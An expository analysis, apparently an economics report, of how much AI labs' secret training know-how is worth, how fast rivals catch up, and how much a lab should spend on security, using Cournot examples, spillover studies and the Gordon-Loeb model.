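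The Carnegie percentages also count innovations without regard to their value. Even if secrecy protects only one innovation in ten, that one may earn most of the firm's profits. The short, very valuable training secrets that AI labs describe could well fit this pattern.

### What a rival needs in order to use a leak

The managers in the Yale survey rated independent research as the best way to learn about a competitor's technology, ahead of licensing it, taking the product apart or hiring the competitor's staff. One manager explained that this research can also help a firm's projects in quite different areas, so repeating work the competitor has already done may be less wasteful than it looks.

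Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal developed this idea in *Innovation and Learning* (1989), which argues that research gives a firm new discoveries and also builds its absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise, understand and use outside knowledge. If a file of 200 settings from a large training run leaked, a team that had spent a year struggling with unstable training might see at once which setting would solve its problem, while a team that had never trained a large model would not know which settings mattered.

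Absorptive capacity complicates Arrow's conclusion about underinvestment. Leaks reduce a firm's reward for making discoveries, but they also give it more to learn from others, which requires researchers of its own. Where know-how leaks freely, a firm may therefore keep spending on research partly to keep up with its rivals' work.

A rival that understands the know-how still has to make money from it. Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, examined why innovators often fail to profit from their work. He argued that when imitation is easy, the profits may go to the owners of complementary assets, such as factories and sales forces, rather than to the developer. Winter, in *The Logic of Appropriability*, credits Teece with filling a significant gap in the earlier theory, which had paid less attention to who else might profit.

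Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, gives the example of the CAT scanner, the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. The scanner grew out of research by Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI. EMI brought it to the United States in 1973, lost its lead to later entrants within six years, and had left the business by the eighth. Royal Crown, a small drinks company, was also first to sell a new product, diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost immediately and took away any significant advantage.

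An innovator depends more on complementary assets when its technology is hard to protect. Teece contrasts the formula for Coca-Cola's syrup, which its owner can keep secret, with the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources, which anyone who knows it can apply. The owner of a well-protected secret has time to build or buy the complementary assets it lacks. Without that protection, the innovator must already own the important assets or lose out to someone who does.

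Some of these assets are generic, meaning a firm can use them for many purposes and can usually rent or buy them. Others are specialised to the innovation and give their owners more bargaining power. In AI, rented computing power is fairly generic, though few companies can obtain enough for a frontier training run. A sales force, many business customers and software written for one type of chip are harder to acquire quickly.

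Complementary assets, such as chips and customers, affect both the rival's gain and the originating lab's loss. Suppose a start-up with few chips and 10,000 customers discovers a way to halve the cost of running a model, and the method leaks to a company with 100 million customers. The large company saves far more than the start-up could have earned from the method on its own. If the large company discovers the method and it leaks to the start-up, the start-up gains a little and the large company may lose almost nothing.

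### Evidence on spillovers and lost business

One firm's research can help other firms by giving them useful knowledge, but it can also hurt them by taking away their customers. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates these two effects in data on American firms.

They measured how close two firms are in technology by comparing the types of patent they hold. Let *T*ᵢ be a list of the shares of firm *i*'s patents that fall into each technology class. The closeness of firms *i* and *j* is then

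TECHᵢⱼ = (*T*ᵢ · *T*ⱼ) / (|*T*ᵢ| × |*T*ⱼ|)

The numerator multiplies the two firms' patent shares in each class and adds up the results. The denominator adjusts for how concentrated each firm's patents are. The measure is 1 if two firms have the same mix of patents and 0 if they have no classes in common. A second measure applies the same formula to the industries in which the firms sell. For each firm, the researchers then added up all other firms' accumulated research spending, once weighted by closeness in technology and once by closeness in sales.

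If a firm's productivity or market value rises when its technological neighbours spend more on research, this suggests that knowledge is spilling over. If its value falls when firms in the same product market spend more, this suggests that it is losing business to them. A boom could create a false impression of spillovers by raising everyone's research and productivity at the same time. Bloom and colleagues addressed this by using changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others.

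Bloom and colleagues found that knowledge spillovers were much larger than the lost business, and estimated that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 and 1,985 firms, up from 705. They estimated the return on additional research at 58% for society and 14% for the firm.

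Economists have reached little consensus on how large such returns are or how to measure spillovers, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026). The estimates also don't directly measure losses from leaks. The 14% is what a firm earned after its rivals had learned whatever they could, so it doesn't show how much more the firm would have earned if they had learned nothing.

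The averages also combine pairs of firms whose relationships differ widely. A maker of medical devices and a maker of aircraft instruments may learn from each other without competing for customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have similar technology and customers, so they should lose much more business to one another than the average pair does. Lucking and colleagues point out that if lost business outweighed spillovers, firms would do too much research and end up in an arms race. They did not find this among American firms as a whole, but their results do not rule it out for a handful of direct competitors.

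### A worked example with two direct competitors

A standard model of competition, named after the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, shows when a rival gains more than the originating lab loses. Two labs sell the same service. Each chooses how much to supply, taking the other's output as given, and the price falls as total supply rises:

price = 100 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂)

Here *q*₁ is the originating lab's output and *q*₂ is the rival's. Secret know-how lets the originating lab supply each unit at a cost of 20. The rival's cost is 20 + *d*, where *d* is the originating lab's cost advantage. After a leak, both have a cost of 20. The results are the same if the know-how instead improves quality and makes customers willing to pay *d* more for each unit.

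The originating lab earns (100 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − 20) × *q*₁. It earns the most when 80 − 2*q*₁ − *q*₂ = 0. For the rival, the equivalent condition is 80 − *d* − *q*₁ − 2*q*₂ = 0. Solving the two equations together gives

*q*₁ = (80 + *d*)/3 and *q*₂ = (80 − 2*d*)/3

At these outputs, each lab's margin per unit equals the number of units it sells, so its profit is the square of its output. If the rival's cost is 40, then *d* is 20. The originating lab sells 33.3 units and earns 1,111, while the rival sells 13.3 units and earns 178. After the leak, each sells 26.7 units and earns 711.

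| | Rival's cost is 40 before the leak | Rival's cost is 60 before the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Originating lab's profit | 1,111 → 711 | 1,600 → 711 |
| Rival's profit | 178 → 711 | 0 → 711 |
| Price | 53.3 → 46.7 | 60 → 46.7 |
| Originating lab's loss | 400 | 889 |
| Rival's gain | 533 | 711 |
| Consumers' gain | 333 | 622 |
| Total gain for all three | 467 | 444 |

The rival gains more than the originating lab loses in the first case and less in the second. The consumers' gain is the increase in the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they actually pay. In this model, it equals the increase in half the square of total output.

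The dividing line follows from the formulas for output. The originating lab loses [(80 + *d*)² − 80²]/9, and the rival gains [80² − (80 − 2*d*)²]/9. Multiplying out, the rival gains more if

320*d* − 4*d*² > 160*d* + *d*²

which simplifies to *d* < 32. When the cost advantage is exactly 32, both amounts are 683. An advantage of 40 or more drives the rival out of the market entirely, so beyond that point the loss stays at 889 and the gain at 711.

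The size of the advantage matters because it determines whether the leak raises the two labs' combined profit. After the leak, they earn 1,422 together, whatever the rival's cost was before. If that cost was 40, they earned 1,289 before the leak, because the rival supplied over a quarter of the market at twice the originating lab's cost. The leak removes this extra cost, which saves the labs more than they lose through tougher competition. If the rival's cost was 60, it sold nothing before the leak, so there was no extra cost to remove. The originating lab had a monopoly worth 1,600, and the leak lowers combined profit by adding a competitor.

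The figure of 32 depends on the numbers in the example. With a straight-line demand curve like this one, the rival gains more than the originating lab loses if the cost advantage is less than two-fifths of the gap between the originating lab's cost and the highest price any customer would pay. That gap is 80 here.

How the labs compete matters even more. Suppose customers see the two services as identical and buy whichever is cheaper, and both labs can supply as much as customers want. With the rival's cost at 40, the originating lab would charge just under 40, sell about 60 units and earn about 1,200. After a leak, the labs would undercut each other until the price reached 20 and neither made a profit. The originating lab would lose its profit of about 1,200 and the rival would gain nothing. Real AI services differ in quality and style, and a shortage of chips limits how much each lab can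 supply, so competition between labs is probably less fierce than this.

### More rivals and separate markets

With several rivals, the outcome depends heavily on how many of them receive the know-how. Suppose the originating lab has a cost of 20 and faces two rivals with costs of 40. If only one rival receives the know-how, perhaps by hiring a researcher who has it, the originating lab loses 275 and the recipient gains 525. The other rival loses 75 because it now faces two low-cost competitors instead of one.

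If the know-how reaches both rivals, as it might after an accidental publication, the originating lab loses 500 and the rivals gain 300 each. Competition between the rivals passes part of the benefit on to customers. When a leak reaches all of the originating lab's rivals, their combined gain exceeds the lab's loss only if the lab's cost advantage was below 160/(*k* + 4), where *k* is the number of rivals. The limit is 32 for one rival, about 27 for two and 20 for four. The originating lab's loss is therefore more likely to exceed its rivals' combined gain when the leak reaches a larger number of direct competitors.

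Separate markets have the opposite effect. Suppose each lab is the only seller in its own country, with the same demand as before. A rival with a cost of 40 would earn 900 without the know-how and 1,600 with it, so it gains 700. Its customers gain 350, and the originating lab loses nothing.

Many rivals compete with the originating lab in some markets but not in others. The rival with a cost of 60 gained only 711 from the leak, while the originating lab lost 889. If that rival also has a market of its own, the know-how raises its profit there from 400 to 1,600, which brings its total gain to 1,911. A lab that sells mainly in its own country or language could be in this position, as could one that uses the know-how for products the originating lab doesn't offer.

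### Why this does not settle how much to spend on security

A lab has no commercial reason to count a rival's gain when it decides how much to spend on security, so whether that gain exceeds the lab's own loss doesn't directly affect the decision. In the two-lab example, preventing a leak that would otherwise be certain is worth only the lab's own loss, which is 400 in one case and 889 in the other.

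It does affect what the decision means for everyone else. In both cases the leak leaves the two labs and their customers better off in total, by 467 or 444. If the know-how already exists and nobody else is affected, the lab is paying to prevent an overall benefit, so by this standard it spends too much on security. To show that it spends too little, one has to identify some further harm from leaks, such as less future research or damage the recipients do with the know-how.

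The same example shows how leaks can discourage research. Suppose both labs start with a cost of 40 and earn 400 each, and one could cut its cost to 20 by spending 500 on research. Its profit would rise by 711 if the secret held, but by only 311, less than the research cost, if the secret leaked at once. The lab will therefore abandon the project if it thinks the chance of an immediate leak is above about 53%. Society would then lose out, because even a leaked discovery would be worth 1,244 to the labs and their customers together, compared with the 500 spent on research.

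However, better protection does not always lead to more useful research. Levin and colleagues warn that a larger prize may only encourage firms to duplicate one another's efforts in the race to win it. Strong protection can also stop competitors from improving on an important discovery. In the semiconductor industry of the 1950s and 1960s, for example, each advance built on earlier ones, and Levin and colleagues suggest that the industry might not have been able to progress so rapidly if firms had had strong protection for their inventions.

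The size of a possible loss is also a poor guide to whether a particular security measure is worth buying. If a lab would lose 889 from a leak, a measure that lowers the chance of the leak by one percentage point is worth about 9 to it. The same measure is worth nothing if a departing researcher would have carried the know-how out in their memory anyway.

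## How much is secret know-how worth in AI, and how fast do rivals catch up?

At the frontier, computing power explains far more of a model's performance than know-how does. Know-how can still be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a lab with a very large training budget, because even a modest gain in efficiency saves it a lot of money. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about three to seven months on most measures. Nobody has shown how much of their catching up comes from leaks.

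### Evidence from 809 language models

If some labs hold valuable secrets, their models should do better than other models trained with the same amount of computation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such an advantage in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and calculated each model's training computation as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. They then estimated this equation:

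ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ *c* + δ + ν + ε

Here *y* is a model's score, adjusted for lucky guesses, and *c* is its training computation. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, a scale that keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100%. β₀ is a constant, and the other terms divide the differences between models' scores into four parts.

| Term | What it captures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
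| β log₁₀ *c* | Scale | Ten times the computation raises the log-odds by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69% |
| δ | Shared progress, meaning improvements over time that are common to all developers | Worth 7.5 times the computation between the first period (to September 2023) and the last (from July 2024) |
| ν | The company's advantage over small developers with the same computation in the same period | Worth from 2.3 times the computation (DeepSeek) to about 61 times (Nvidia) |
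| ε | Whatever is particular to one model | A 41-fold difference in efficiency between models near the top and bottom of the range |

The figures in the last three rows show how much extra computation would have had the same effect. For shared progress, δ is 0.692 in the last period. Dividing this by the exact value of β, 0.789, gives 0.877, and 10 to the power of 0.877 is about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much computation to match a score that a typical developer reached in late 2024.

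Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training computation. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2, which scored 30%, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85% and used about 5,000 times as much training computation. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5 between the two models. Scale alone would have raised them by 2.9, while shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two companies added only 0.3. Differences particular to the two models subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 was relative to Meta's.

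A small share of performance can still be worth a lot of money. On this scale, a company advantage of 0.3 equals the gain from slightly more than doubling computation. That is tiny compared with a 5,000-fold increase, but a lab that spends $1 billion on a training run would have to spend over $1 billion more to get the same improvement by adding computation.

Know-how matters more for small, cheap models. From early 2023 to the end of the period, the computation needed by the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15% fell about 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold if small developers are included. Company advantages and shared progress contributed about equally to the 50-fold reduction. If this kind of know-how leaked, it would help a rival undercut the lab that developed it on price more than it would help the rival build the best model in the world.

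### What a company's advantage consists of

The company term includes secret techniques, but also better data, skilled engineering and training on the output of larger models. The formula counts only the computation used to train the model itself, so a model trained on a larger one's output looks more efficient than it is. This probably explains part of Microsoft's 60-fold advantage, since Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models generated.

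Nvidia and Microsoft have the largest advantages in the study. The estimates are least certain for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the labs whose secrets are most in dispute. Those estimates are positive, but their margins of error are so wide that any of the three labs might be no more efficient than a small developer. For large closed models, Mertens and colleagues also had to rely on one website's estimates of size and training data. When they repeated the analysis without those estimates, they still found that scale was the main source of progress at the frontier.

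Leaks may also hide some of the value of secrets. If a lab discovers a technique and all its rivals learn of it within months, most of the benefit appears in the equation as shared progress. A small advantage for individual companies could therefore mean either that labs have few valuable secrets or that they have many but cannot keep them.

Most of the results come from a single test. On another test, a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress was worth 11 times the computation instead of 7.5, and company advantages mattered somewhat more. The data end in March 2025 and leave out ten reasoning models, because the researchers could not measure the computation such models use while answering. When those ten were included, the estimates showed frontier progress depending less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. Reasoning models and post-training have become much more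 important, so know-how may well account for more of the frontier's progress now than it did in this sample.

### What one technique is worth to different labs

Suppose a lab discovers a technique that halves the computation needed to train a model of a given quality. The technique saves $500 million on a $1 billion training run and $50 million on a $100 million run. If it leaks to two rivals with those budgets, the richer one saves ten times as much as the other.

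The cost of getting the technique to work matters more for the poorer rival. If each rival first has to spend $60 million on engineers and experiments, the richer one is still $440 million better off after a single run, while the poorer one is $10 million worse off. The poorer rival might do better to wait until somebody publishes the method.

Labs can also keep their budgets the same and train better models, and the equation above gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose a small lab's model scores 50% and a large lab is identical except that it has ten times the computation.

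| Who has the technique | Large lab's score | Small lab's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | 69% | 50% | 19 |
| Only the large lab | 74% | 50% | 24 |
| Both, after a leak | 74% | 56% | 18 |

The leak helps the small lab but leaves it almost as far behind as it was before anyone discovered the technique. To close the gap, the small lab would need know-how that the large lab lacked and that was worth a tenfold increase in computation. A second large lab would go from 69% to 74% with the same leak and catch up immediately.

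*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of more efficient training. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and the developers with the most computing power can reach a higher level than before (the performance effect). The leaders therefore stay ahead even as everyone else improves, except where better performance stops being useful. For example, programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders in that field have almost no room to stay ahead.

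The example includes only the cost of training the final model, but a leak can also spare a rival the experiments that led to the discovery. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model used $5.6 million of computation, excluding earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. That hardware served many projects, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that knowing which ideas to skip may be worth much more than a cheaper final run.

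### Can know-how make up for a shortage of chips?

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as two of its Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether labs with far less computing power could keep up by using their chips more efficiently. Such labs could make discoveries faster than the leaders, copy the leaders' discoveries, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Whichever method they use, they catch up only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders, because a tenfold gap stays the same if both sides become twice as efficient.

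Epoch AI doubts that labs with few chips can make discoveries faster than labs with many. A shortage encourages labs to try risky ideas that might save computation, whereas a leader has more to lose if an unproven method spoils a huge training run. But experiments also need chips, and take up most of the computing power that AI labs buy. The largest labs can test more ideas, and at the scale where they will use them. Some discoveries, such as the transformer, also bring greater savings in larger training runs.

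Copying is limited as a way to catch up because know-how flows in both directions. The leading labs read their poorer competitors' papers, study their open-weight models and hire their researchers. Copying also takes time. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would move on in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more computation on experiments than on final training runs, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that they cannot simply copy what they need. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since a lab also has to run experiments to adapt a copied method to its own models.

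Distillation is the most promising of the three, because it mostly helps the follower. Epoch AI estimates that it could make a lab several times more efficient, though probably not ten times. The evidence is limited. Olmo 3, an open-weight model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one of several methods its developers used.

These gains multiply, so if distillation made a lab four times as efficient and leaked techniques doubled that, the lab would have made up for an eightfold shortage of chips. Epoch AI's conclusion that know-how probably cannot close a tenfold gap therefore depends heavily on the claim that leaks help the leaders about as much as the followers. That claim is plausible for published research and for researchers who change jobs, but less so for espionage, where one side may take much more than it loses. Epoch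 AI also leaves open the possibility that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could let a poorer lab catch up.

The shortage of chips may also get worse. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Know-how also cannot replace customers. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Interconnects, a newsletter on language models, suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. A rival that learned the method would still need users to provide that feedback.

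### How many valuable secrets do labs have?

Researchers disagree about how much important know-how is still secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that theft could save an adversary years of AI development and wipe out advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. They note that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months.

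At that rate, a lab whose methods are *m* months ahead of a rival's needs roughly 2^(−*m*/8) times the computation its rival needs to reach the same performance.

| Lead in methods | Computation needed, compared with the rival | Saving on a run that would cost the rival $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 77% | $230 million |
| 8 months | 50% | $500 million |
| 24 months | 12.5% | $875 million |

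These figures are upper limits on the value of secrets, because researchers publish some of the progress and everyone can use it. A theft can save two years of work on methods only if the thief is two years behind. That might be true of a government or company with plenty of chips and little experience training large models, but probably not of the labs that already release competitive ones.

Buck and Anders take nearly the opposite view in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They argue that AI companies don't have many important technical secrets. Buck, who drafted the post, is an outside researcher with many contacts at the labs. Buck's best guess is that having a lab's private information would be about as useful as knowing everything outsiders will know in two and a half months.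 Lab employees Buck asked gave similar answers.

This estimate covers information that helps make AI safe, rather than commercially valuable information. Buck cares most about how labs train models to behave well and how they respond to warning signs. The exact settings of a training run hardly matter for safety, but they could be very valuable to a competitor. The post's main evidence on the commercial question is that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, though according to a footnote, distillation makes this gap look smaller than the gap in methods.

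The exceptions in the post are more informative. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the rule for compute-optimal training before DeepMind published it in 2022, so although the rule was secret, it gave none of the three labs an advantage over the others. By contrast, OpenAI kept its work on reasoning, one of the most important recent advances in AI, to itself from at least November 2023 until it announced o1 about ten months later.

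Both views can be right if the value of secrets is very uneven. A lab may have hundreds of minor techniques that its rivals have already matched in some other way, and once every few years make a discovery, such as reasoning, that puts it well ahead. An outsider who asks about the typical secret will conclude there is little to steal, while a security team has to worry about the rare exception.

### How far behind are the followers?

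Open-weight models are a useful guide to how fast followers catch up, because many of the best ones come from Chinese companies with far fewer chips than the leading American labs. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched each major open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

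The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Several other major releases since 2024 were also roughly two to six months behind at launch, including Meta's Llama 3.1 (71 days) and DeepSeek's R1 (130 days).

How fast rivals catch up also depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), both looked at hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's research, includes a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs.

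| What the test measured | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |

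The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

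The leading closed labs are much closer to one another. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic took the lead alone the following month. Such labs could still gain a lot from one another's secrets, because two labs can reach the same score by different methods, and each would then improve by learning the other's.

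### Why a short lag does not show that leaks caused it

Followers could stay three months behind without any leaks. They can read published research, make the same discoveries independently and learn from products on the market. They may also be good at the work. The newsletter Interconnects attributes the strength of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, to steady improvement in well-known areas such as data, algorithms and network design. It attributes DeepSeek's success with R1 to how quickly the company turned to reasoning models.

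A strong lab can also catch up very quickly once it knows what is possible. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic built its own reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic may have had inside information, or it may already have been working on a similar project.

The lag between two labs' products also differs from the lag between their discoveries. OpenAI had worked on reasoning for at least ten months before it announced o1. A rival that matched o1 three months after the announcement would have been three months behind by the usual measure, but it would have matched o1 at least 13 months after OpenAI started the project. A follower can also use distillation to copy a model's abilities and still know little about how to produce them.

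Measuring the effect of leaks requires knowing how long the same rivals would have taken to catch up without them. Labs have become more secretive, so changes in the lag over time might offer a clue. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 and almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. But Raschka's figures begin in May 2024, after that change, so they can't show whether secrecy lengthened the lag.

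### If AI systems do the research

AI systems that carry out AI research could shorten or lengthen the time a secret lasts, depending on which labs have those systems. Suppose a rival would need eight months to rediscover a technique. If automation makes everyone's research four times as fast, the rival needs only two months. A thief whose training run still takes three months would then gain little, because other labs would have found the technique before the run ended.

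If only the originating lab's research speeds up, the rival still needs eight months. In that time the originating lab does what would once have been 32 months of research, and it may well replace the technique with something better. The old technique is then worth little to its owner but could still be very useful to the rival. A leak at that point would hurt the originating lab less than it would today, unless it helped the rival catch up in automated research.

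The second case is more likely if automated research needs a lot of computing power, since the labs with the most chips can run the most AI researchers. Pilz and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the benefit was noticeable at most. It expected the benefit to become much larger within a few years and to widen the gap between labs, even if their shares of the world's chips stayed the same.

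A lab that was clearly ahead would also have less reason to release its best models. If it withheld them, competitors could not distil them or learn from their release that a new approach worked. Buck and Anders expect that gossip between labs might also stop. They add that a two-month delay would matter far more than it does now, because the leading lab would make much more progress in that time.

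## How much does it pay a lab to spend on security?

A lab gains by spending more on security as long as each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of its own expected losses. The best amount is usually far below what the lab could lose, so a sensible lab accepts some risk of a leak. In the example below, a lab with a secret worth $1 billion spends about $61 million and leaves a 7% chance of a leak. It spends less if another lab has the same secret and guards it badly.

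### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built the standard model of this decision, in which a firm with valuable information and some existing security chooses how much more to spend.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | The firm's own loss if the information gets out | $1 billion |
| *t* | The probability that somebody tries to take it | 1 |
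| *L* | The potential loss, *t* × λ | $1 billion |
| *v* | Vulnerability, the probability that an attempt succeeds without extra security | 0.5 |
| *z* | Extra spending on security | The firm chooses this |
| *S*(*z*, *v*) | The probability that an attempt succeeds after the firm has spent *z* | 0.5/(*z*/10 + 1), with *z* in $ millions |
| α and β | How productive the spending is | 0.1 and 1 |

The loss λ covers the profits the firm expects to lose, now and later, but no harm to anyone else. Without extra security, the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* lowers it to *S*(*z*, *v*)*L*, so the net benefit of the spending is

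[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always lowers the probability of a breach, but that each dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The net benefit is then greatest at the spending level *z*\* where

−*S*′(*z*\*, *v*) × *L* = 1

Here *S*′ is the rate at which the probability changes as spending rises. The left side is the expected loss that the last dollar spent prevents, and the right side is that dollar.

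To get figures out of the model, one has to choose a formula for *S*. Gordon and Loeb studied two families:

*S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1)

For the first family, the best spending is

*z*\* = [(*v*αβ*L*)^(1/(β + 1)) − 1]/α

If this comes out negative, the firm should spend nothing.

### A secret worth $1 billion

The example uses the first family. The lab starts with a 50% chance of a leak, and its first $10 million of extra spending halves that to 25%. With *L* = 1,000 (in $ millions), the formula gives (√50 − 1)/0.1, or about $61 million.

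| Extra spending ($ millions) | Chance of a leak | Expected loss ($ millions) | Spending plus expected loss ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| 20 | 16.7% | 167 | 187 |
| 40 | 10% | 100 | 140 |
| 61 | 7.1% | 71 | 131 |
| 100 | 4.5% | 45 | 145 |
| 200 | 2.4% | 24 | 224 |

The first $20 million spent on security prevents $333 million of expected losses. Raising spending from $100 million to $200 million prevents only about $22 million more, so a lab that cares only about its own money stops well before $200 million. If the secret leaks anyway, that doesn't show the lab was careless.

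These figures illustrate the method and don't estimate any real lab's costs. Gordon and Loeb admit that firms have no simple way to estimate the probabilities. The results also depend heavily on how productive security spending is. If it were a tenth as productive (α = 0.01), the lab would spend $124 million, twice as much, and still face a 22% risk. If it were one-fiftieth as productive, the lab would spend nothing. A large security budget may therefore mean only that each dollar buys little protection.

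The example also covers only one secret, whereas many security measures protect everything on a lab's computers. With five such secrets behind the same defences, the potential loss is $5 billion and the lab does best to spend $148 million in total. That is about $30 million per secret, less than it would spend to protect each one separately.

Gordon and Loeb's model has a single period, so the $61 million has to last for as long as the secret is valuable. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) adds time to the model. Security goes out of date at a steady rate, so a firm has to keep spending to stay as safe as it was. If a quarter of the protection wore out each year, a lab would need about $15 million a year to maintain $61 million worth. Attacks also come in bursts, for example after somebody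 discovers a flaw in widely used software. Callegaro and colleagues calculate that a firm does better if it raises its spending when a burst begins and lowers it as the burst subsides.

### Is 37% of the expected loss a ceiling?

In the example, the lab spends 12% of its expected loss of $500 million. Gordon and Loeb proved that for both of their families of formulas, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. When β is 1, as it is here, the limit is 25%.

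Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, showed that the 37% limit holds much more widely, whenever *S* is log-convex in spending. This means that each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the one before. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), Baryshnikov proved the same result independently.

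The proof is short. Let *R* be the expected loss that remains at the best level of spending. At that point the last dollar saves exactly one dollar, so it cuts the remaining loss by a fraction 1/*R*. Every earlier dollar cut the loss by at least that fraction. The original expected loss must therefore have been at least *R* × *e*^(*z*\*/*R*). Writing *x* for *z*\*/*R*, this gives

*z*\*/(*vL*) ≤ *x* × *e*^(−*x*)

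The right-hand side is largest when *x* = 1, where it equals 1/*e*.

Log-convexity is a reasonable assumption for a firm that can choose from many independent security measures. Each measure multiplies the risk by some factor, and the firm buys those with the largest effect per dollar first, so each later dollar reduces the remaining risk by a smaller percentage.

The assumption fails if enough spending can eliminate a risk completely. Gordon and Loeb rule that out, but Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, altered such cases so that a little risk always remains. The altered cases satisfy all the original assumptions, yet optimal spending can still come close to 50% of the expected loss. When Willemson relaxed one technical condition, it could come arbitrarily close to 100%. In the extreme case, the risk falls in a straight line as spending rises, until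 it reaches zero. If removing an expected loss of $500 million this way cost $490 million, each dollar would save slightly more than a dollar, and the firm should spend all $490 million.

For AI labs, the more important exception is probably a large fixed cost. A lab might have to pay $300 million for an isolated research facility before any further measures did much good. In the example, it would then pay the $300 million plus the $61 million, or 72% of its expected loss, and still be $69 million better off. If the facility cost $400 million, the lab would do better to spend nothing. Gordon and Loeb recognise that their limit depends on there being no such costs, and they justify this condition by assuming that the firm already has basic security.

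The 37% rule is therefore useful as a warning against spending as much on a secret as it is worth, but not as a spending target. Willemson points out that nobody has shown that either of the original formulas describes a real security problem.

### When another lab has the same secret

When two labs hold the same secret, neither can protect it on its own. This can easily happen, because researchers change jobs and labs make the same discoveries independently. As an earlier section described, OpenAI and Anthropic both knew the rule for compute-optimal training before DeepMind published it.

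If the second lab leaks the secret half the time, the first lab's security makes a difference only in the other half. With *q* as the probability that the second lab leaks, the first lab's expected cost becomes

*L* × [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *S*] + *z*

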